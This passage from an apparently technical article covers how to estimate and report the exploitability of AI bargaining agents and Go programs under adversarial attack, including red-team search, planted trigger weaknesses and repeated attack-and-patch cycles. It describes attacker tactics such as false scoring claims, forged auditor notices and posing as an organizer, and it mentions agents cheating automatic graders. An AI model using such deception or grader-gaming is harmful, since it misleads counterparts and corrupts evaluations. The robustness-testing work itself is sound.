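In the shared-project game, the attacker reached the ceiling against GPT-OSS-120B, so the measured score equals the true exploitability. Against GPT-5.2, the true value could be anywhere from 31.3 to 70, so the attack achieved at least 45 percent of it and perhaps all. Every percentage in the table is likewise a lower bound on the fraction of V\* that the attacker achieved, because it is calculated by dividing by the ceiling.

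Sampling error makes these ranges a little wider. The published 95 percent interval for the score of 31.3 runs from 26.6 to 36.0, so a more careful range for GPT-5.2 would start at about 27. For GPT-OSS-120B, the published interval has zero width, from 70.00 to 70.00, because all 20 test episodes gave the same score. This understates the uncertainty, since an attacker that succeeds 86 percent of the time still has a 5 percent chance of 20 successes in a row. If its failures score 0, its true average could be as low as about 60, which is still a very strong result.

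A tester can sometimes lower the ceiling by adding a filter to the target's software, as in the earlier bargaining example. If a filter stopped the target from committing more than 70 in the shared-project game, the attacker would have to pay at least 30 and could earn at most 40. This limit would hold for every message, including those no search has tried. It applies only to the agent with the filter and does not measure how well the model itself resists manipulation.

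### Upper bounds from samples

In a small enough game, a tester can get a much tighter upper bound from the target's choices. An opponent in matching pennies has only two actions and can't send messages, so its best response depends only on how often the target picks each action.

In the simplest version, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. If the target plays heads with probability *p*, a best response earns |2*p* − 1|. If a tester collects 10 replies and 5 are heads, the 95 percent confidence interval for *p* runs from about 0.19 to 0.81, so V\* could be as high as 0.63. With 20 heads in 40 replies, the interval narrows to 0.34 to 0.66, and the upper bound on V\* falls to 0.32.

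Foster reports both kinds of figure for six models that could use a random-number tool. As described earlier, the score comes from choosing the opponent's action with half of a model's replies to each prompt and testing it on the other half. The bounds are for an opponent that knows the model's exact probabilities. All figures are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff:

| Model | Replies per prompt | Gain on the other half | Bounds for a fully informed opponent |
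|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 40 | 13.7 | 8.7 to 18.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 40 | 11.1 | 6.3 to 16.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 40 | 3.9 | 0 to 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 6.6 | 0 to 15.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10 | 3.7 | 0 to 18.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | −1.5 | 0 to 14.3 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 has the best score, and the opponent did slightly worse against it than in equilibrium. But a fully informed opponent might still gain 14.3 percent, which is more than the estimated gain against Gemma 4, so Haiku may be the more exploitable of the two. The upper bounds for the three commercial models are loose partly because Foster collected fewer replies from them to save money.

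The negative score is valid. When a model mixes almost evenly, five replies are often too few to show which action it favors, so the opponent picks the wrong one about as often as the right one. A fully informed opponent would never do worse than in equilibrium, so the bounds start at 0.

These bounds apply only when the tool is available. Without it, the models were far more predictable, and the same kind of opponent gained between 16 and 56 percent. Foster designed this analysis after reading the replies, so it would be useful to repeat it with new ones.

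The approach quickly becomes impractical as games get larger. Suppose an attacker can make one offer to split 100 units, in whole numbers and without a message. The tester then needs 101 acceptance rates, one for each split. If a refusal allows a second offer, the reply to it may depend on both offers, so the tester must sample 101 × 101 = 10,201 pairs. Sampling each pair 40 times takes over 400,000 replies. When the attacker can also write messages, there are far too many situations to sample, and the payoff ceiling is usually the only upper bound available.

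### Fixed pools of opponents

Some researchers skip the search and report the target's worst result against a fixed set of opponents. Hennes and colleagues did this with their 43 rock-paper-scissors bots. One agent they tested was based on the largest Gemma 3 model. Before each throw, the model reads the match history and predicts the opponent's next move, and the agent plays the move that beats it.

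The most successful bot beat the agent by an average of 67 throws in a match of 1,000, and the bots that had won the original programming competitions beat it by only 29 and 36. These small margins may understate the agent's weakness, because programmers wrote the bots to beat each other, years before Gemma existed.

An attacker built for this agent could do much better. Gemma 3's weights are public, so anyone can run the same model on the same history. If the agent always acts on the model's most likely prediction, the attacker can work out every throw in advance and win nearly all 1,000. If the agent samples its predictions at random, the attacker would win fewer. Margins of this size do occur, as when the Gemma agent beat one of the simpler bots by 991 throws. The pool's figure of 67 could therefore be too low by a factor of about 15.

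Measured exploitability depends heavily on what the adversary knows. The bot pibot plays a fixed sequence of moves. A player who knows the sequence wins every throw, so pibot's exploitability is 1,000, the maximum. Yet the Gemma agent finished an average of 28.5 throws behind pibot. If the pool had consisted only of the Gemma agent, pibot would have appeared unexploitable.

A pool is still useful for comparing agents with little compute, and the target's worst result against it gives a valid lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error. But playing more matches doesn't tighten the bound, because the opponents don't learn anything about the target. If developers train an agent against the pool, they may also lower the bound by fixing only the weaknesses that those opponents exploit.

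### One flaw or many?

Timbers and colleagues themselves raise the objection that exploitability may be the wrong thing to measure, however accurately it is estimated. A strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is clearly better than a program that always resigns. But a best response beats both every time, so they have the same exploitability.

The problem is most serious in games like chess and Go, where nothing is hidden and a program may always play the same move in the same position. If the program makes a losing mistake in one line that its opponent can force, a best response will steer every game into that line, so almost every program is maximally exploitable. Payoffs in bargaining vary more, but an agent that negotiates well until it reads one strange sentence may still have the same V\* as one that accepts any offer.

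Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training an attacker needs before it succeeds. They tested this on their own version of AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with search. In Go, their attacker learned to win however long the target searched before each move, but it took longer to find an exploit when the target searched more. An ordinary exploitability score would have been the same for every amount of search.

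For a language agent, a tester could plot the best held-out score against the attacker's budget in episodes or tokens. Here is a constructed example with two targets in the bargaining game, both with a V\* of 70:

| Attacker's budget (episodes) | Score against a target with one rare flaw | Score against a target that accepts anything |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 23 | 70 |
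| 100,000 | 70 | 70 |

The whole curve shows both that one target has a flaw and that the flaw was hard to find. A reader who saw only the last row would think the targets were equally bad, and a tester who stopped at 10,000 episodes would have concluded that this target was nearly sound.

Finding a rare flaw is partly luck, so the tester should repeat the search several times and show how much the results vary. The curve may also rise again after a flat stretch, as it did for the haggling buyer. Even if it levels off for good, it does so at or below V_M, the most that the method can achieve, which may be far below V\*.

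A curve can even make a weak target look strong. Timbers and colleagues attacked versions of their chess program from different stages of its training. Their attacker learned to beat the version from 50,000 training steps but made no progress against those from 100,000 steps or later. The program was not especially good. Even with search, it couldn't beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, above level 5. The researchers think the attacker failed because it never won a game at the start and so had nothing to learn from. They suggest starting the attacker from a network already trained on games the target played against itself.

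The budget also measures how many episodes it takes to find an exploit. Finding the rare flaw in the table might take 100,000 episodes, but anyone who then learns the sentence can use it in their first negotiation. The curve is therefore most informative about an agent whose opponents each have to start from scratch. If thousands of companies use the same agent and its opponents can share what they find, the right-hand end of the curve, where budgets are large, matters more, and the old objection to worst-case scores is much weaker.

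## When does a failed attack show that an agent is robust?

Suppose an attacker earns no more from an agent than an ordinary opponent would, and the tester concludes that there is little to exploit. The strength of this inference depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the agent had a weakness. Say the tester initially puts the probability of a serious weakness at 50 percent. If the attack would find one 90 percent of the time, a failure lowers that probability to 9 percent. If the attack would find one only 20 percent of the time, a failure lowers it only to 44 percent.

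An attack can fail against a weak agent for many reasons:

- The training run may break down. When Piche and colleagues applied settings that worked for Qwen-2.5-7B to another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs collapsed. After roughly 400 steps the model's word choices became much more random and its replies malformed.
- The tester may stop too early. The attack on GPT-5 nano began to pay only after about 150 steps, so a tester who stopped at 100 would have missed it.
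- The attacker may start from a bad place. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained one attacker against the Go program KataGo, starting from a copy of KataGo itself. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, although another attacker beat the same version of KataGo in 97 percent of games.
- The attacker model may be too weak to carry out the exploit, or may never write the kind of message that would work.
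- The test may include too few episodes to reveal an attack that works only occasionally.

### No successes in 20 episodes

The earlier calculation for 20 successes in a row also applies to failures. An attacker that succeeds 14 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of failing 20 times in a row. So after 20 straight failures, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that this attacker succeeds less than about 14 percent of the time. Such an attacker could still gain a lot. In the bargaining game where an ordinary opponent earns about 20 and the maximum payoff is 70, an attacker that earns 70 in 14 percent of episodes and 20 in the rest averages about 7 units more per episode than an ordinary opponent.

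If an attacker fails in every one of a large number of episodes, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its win rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes, so 300 failures would bring it down to 1 percent. But the limit applies only to the attacker that played those episodes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, and the attacker that had relied on early passes then lost all 1,000 games, so its true win rate was very probably below 0.3 percent. A new attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games against KataGo with the same rule, even though KataGo was searching deeply enough to be much stronger than any human.

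### Training an agent to reciprocate

The best evidence of robustness in a language agent comes from a method called Advantage Alignment, which Piche and colleagues adapted for language models. It changes the credit that an agent gets for a move during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment uses

own advantage + β × γ × opponent's advantage × S.

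S is a sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more. β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is the discount factor. Training favors moves that help the opponent when the agent has been doing well (S is positive) and moves that hurt the opponent when the agent has been doing badly (S is negative).

For example, suppose an agent in Trust-and-Split, the coin-dividing game, has the losing hand and its opponent asks for all ten coins. If the agent asks for none instead of ten, it gives up 5 points and its opponent gains 50. In units of 100 points, the two advantages are −0.05 and 0.5. Piche and colleagues used β = 2 and γ = 0.96 in this game. If S is 0.3, the credit for yielding is

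−0.05 + 2 × 0.96 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.24,

so yielding becomes more likely. If S is −0.3, the credit is −0.34 and yielding becomes less likely.

During training, an agent played against its current self half the time and earlier versions of itself the other half. In a published example, the finished agent asked for everything after its opponent got greedy, then went back to sharing once the opponent did. Without the extra term, agents averaged 29.0 points a round, close to the 27.5 that two greedy players get, compared with 41.3 for the full method.

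### A failed attack with a positive control

Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new attackers against them, rewarding each attacker only for its own payoff. On average across eight random seeds, the attackers learned to cooperate.

This null result is more convincing than most because the same training algorithm, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, had produced an attacker that exploited GPT-OSS-120B in the same game. That attack is a positive control, showing that the reward works, that the small model can learn to deceive, and that the game allows exploitation.

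The number of runs matters too. Even if all three runs against GPT-OSS-120B succeeded, the method's true success rate per run could be as low as 37 percent, since a method with that rate would succeed in all three about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, a single failed run against an equally exploitable agent would be unsurprising, but eight runs would all fail only about 2.5 percent of the time. So the Advantage Alignment agents are very probably harder for this attacker to exploit than GPT-OSS-120B.

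That is a much weaker claim than robustness, because GPT-OSS-120B was an easy target that the attacker began to exploit after only about 50 steps. A harder control would be a copy of the Advantage Alignment agent with a planted weakness, such as an extra instruction to ask for no coins whenever the opponent mentions a particular topic. By making the trigger rarer, the tester could estimate how obscure a weakness must be before the attack misses it.

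The control should also get the same amount of training. Each run against GPT-OSS-120B took about 56 hours on one H100 chip, compared with about 12 hours against the Advantage Alignment agents. This may only be because GPT-OSS-120B took longer to reply, so it would be better to compare the number of training steps.

All the attackers used one model family and one algorithm. GPT-5.2 wrote a convincing official notice in the prompt search, but a 7-billion-parameter model may never write one, so its failure is little evidence about how the agents would respond to such messages.

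The average over eight seeds may also mix two different outcomes. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment agents had turned greedy during their own training. When the agents played against themselves, they averaged 41.6 points with a standard deviation of 8.5 between seeds, which is about what six agents at 46 and two at 27.5 would produce. An attacker can neither exploit nor cooperate with an agent that always asks for ten coins. Separate results for each seed would show how many of the agents were both cooperative and hard to exploit.

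### Small losses to greedy opponents

The agents lost slightly to greedy opponents that Piche and colleagues had trained separately. They averaged 26.2 points a round, 1.3 less than the 27.5 they could have guaranteed themselves, while the opponents averaged 30.0. Agents trained instead to maximize the two players' total payoff got 17.5 against greedy opponents, who got 50.6.

The agents seem to have sometimes asked for too little when they had the winning hand, a mistake that loses them far more than the opponent gains. Trusting the opponent in the first round or two doesn't explain the loss well. Yielding with a losing hand gives the opponent ten times what the agent loses, but these opponents gained only about twice what the agents lost (2.5 points over 27.5). An attacker might find a way to make agents ask for too little more often.

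The attacker's reward also does little to reinforce some harmful tactics. Suppose the attacker cooperates for nine rounds and then asks for all ten coins in the last, when the target can no longer retaliate. With a winning hand, it would have asked for ten anyway. With a losing hand, if the target also asks for ten, the attacker gains 5 points and the target loses 50. Averaged over both hands, the target loses 25 points, while the attacker gains 2.5 on a total of about 500, which is easy to miss among the random differences between episodes. Training a second attacker to minimize the target's payoff would better test for this kind of harm.

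### Patching an agent against known attacks

Most developers who find a weakness will try to fix it and then test the fix, as Wang and colleagues did with the targets of their profit-driven search. For the bargaining game, they gave the target model the episodes it had ended with a loss, and it summarized its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules. They then added the rules to the start of the target's prompt and ran the same attacker again.

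All six targets went from a loss to a profit. GPT-OSS-120B's average payoff rose from −25 to 7, and GPT-5.2's from −13.1 to 9.3. Since the two players' payoffs add up to at most 40, the attacker that had earned 65 from GPT-OSS-120B could now have earned at most 33.

The rules clearly help against that attacker, but they came from its episodes, so the experiment doesn't show whether they help against other attackers. It measures U(old attacker, patched target), which is only a lower bound on V\*(patched target).

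Suppose a target will give up 65 units if it believes a false claim about the scoring, and 60 if it believes a forged notice from an auditor. The search finds the false claim, and the developer adds a rule against believing it. The old attacker's score might fall from 65 to 20, but V\* falls only from 65 to 60 because the forged notice still works. A patch could also raise V\*. If the new rule tells the target to trust only the organizers about scoring, an attacker that poses as an organizer may get more than 65 units.

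The patched GPT-OSS-120B also still earned less than the roughly 19.5 it would have earned against the original, unoptimized attacker if every episode had ended in a deal. The rules therefore recovered most, but not all, of what it had lost to the attack.

Wang and colleagues recognize that a proper test requires a new search against the patched target. They report preliminary evidence that patched targets still do well against re-optimized attackers in most settings, though a minority of cases need further rounds of attack and repair. This is encouraging, but they give no figures, so we can't tell how much exploitability fell or which targets remained weak. In a related area, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that training a model jointly with its attacker cut the success rate of one adaptive jailbreak method from 48.8 to 10.0 percent.

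### Repeated attacks on Go programs

Researchers have repeated this cycle of attack and repair several times in Go. The attacker used a different strategy to beat KataGo despite the rule against early passing. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker was not good at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it.

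KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its practice games from ring positions. Tseng and colleagues later attacked newer versions, and also ran their own defense, in which they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The table shows how old and new attackers did after each defense:

| Defense | Old attackers' win rate | New attacker's win rate |
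|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0% | 95.7% |
| Five months of practice on ring positions | 0% | 47% |
| More practice, including positions from two later attackers | 3% and 0% | 75% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A few percent | 59% |

KataGo examined 4,096 possibilities per move against the new attackers and often fewer against the old ones, which should have made it easier for the old ones to win. Even so, all four defenses nearly eliminated the old attackers' wins, so a tester who ran only those attackers would have judged every defense a success.

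The new attacker in the third row needed 293 days of computing on one graphics chip because it started from an earlier attacker. That is about 0.7 percent of the compute used to train the KataGo version it beat, or 9 percent including the earlier attacker's training. A robustness test that always starts from scratch may greatly overestimate the compute needed by someone who already has an earlier attacker.

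The defenses had some effect. Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh attacker against the final program from their nine rounds, without letting it practise on the intermediate versions. It won 81 percent of games when the program examined 512 possibilities per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096, and its progress had levelled off. From this run alone, the program would have seemed nearly safe at the higher setting. But the attacker from the ninth round won 59 percent of games at that setting, and 42 percent even when the program examined 65,536 possibilities.

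The attackers from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds also did poorly against the programs they had trained on. Those programs looked unusually strong until the ninth attacker beat them all. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers probably got stuck refining the first tactic that partly worked. A tester can check for this with little extra work by running every new attacker against the older targets as well.

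Failed patches may do less damage in language games than in Go, where a single blunder can lose the whole game. A flawed bargainer, for example, may lose only part of the profit. But attackers can send a language agent any text, while in Go they can only place stones or pass, so they have many more ways around a language agent's patch.

### What should a robustness claim report?

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) offers a useful example from another field, a method for repairing the automatic graders that check AI agents' work so that agents can't pass by cheating. The weaker Gemini 3 Flash attacked the graders and wrote the repairs. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had played no part in the repairs, then attacked the repaired graders. The evaluation also measured how often these graders accepted legitimate solutions, because a grader that rejects everything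 would stop every attack.

Negotiating agents need the same check, since an agent that refuses every deal can't be talked into a bad one. A tester should therefore report how a patched agent does against ordinary and cooperative opponents, along with:

- the exact model, prompt, settings and message contract, with a new attack after any change to them;
- every attack method tried, including its starting point, its training steps or episodes, and the result of each run;
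- positive controls that used the same methods and budget, including some weaknesses that are hard to find;
- after a patch, separate results for the old attacker, a new one that starts from it, and a new one that starts from scratch;
- the best attacker's score on held-out episodes, with an upper confidence limit and a count of any excluded episodes.

With invented numbers, a claim about a bargaining agent might read as follows:

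> Under the bluffing contract, we ran three attack methods five times each, with up to 30,000 episodes per run. The best attacker earned 24 of a possible 70, with an upper 95 percent limit of 26 from 200 fresh episodes. The same methods found nine of the ten weaknesses we had planted in copies of the agent, missing one that required a specific phrase. The agent earned 19 against ordinary opponents, the same as before the patch.

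The limit of 26 applies only to the best attacker found, and V\* could still be as high as 70. But a reader can see which attacks the tester tried and what to try next, which for this agent might be a search for rare phrases or a contract that lets the attacker pose as an official.
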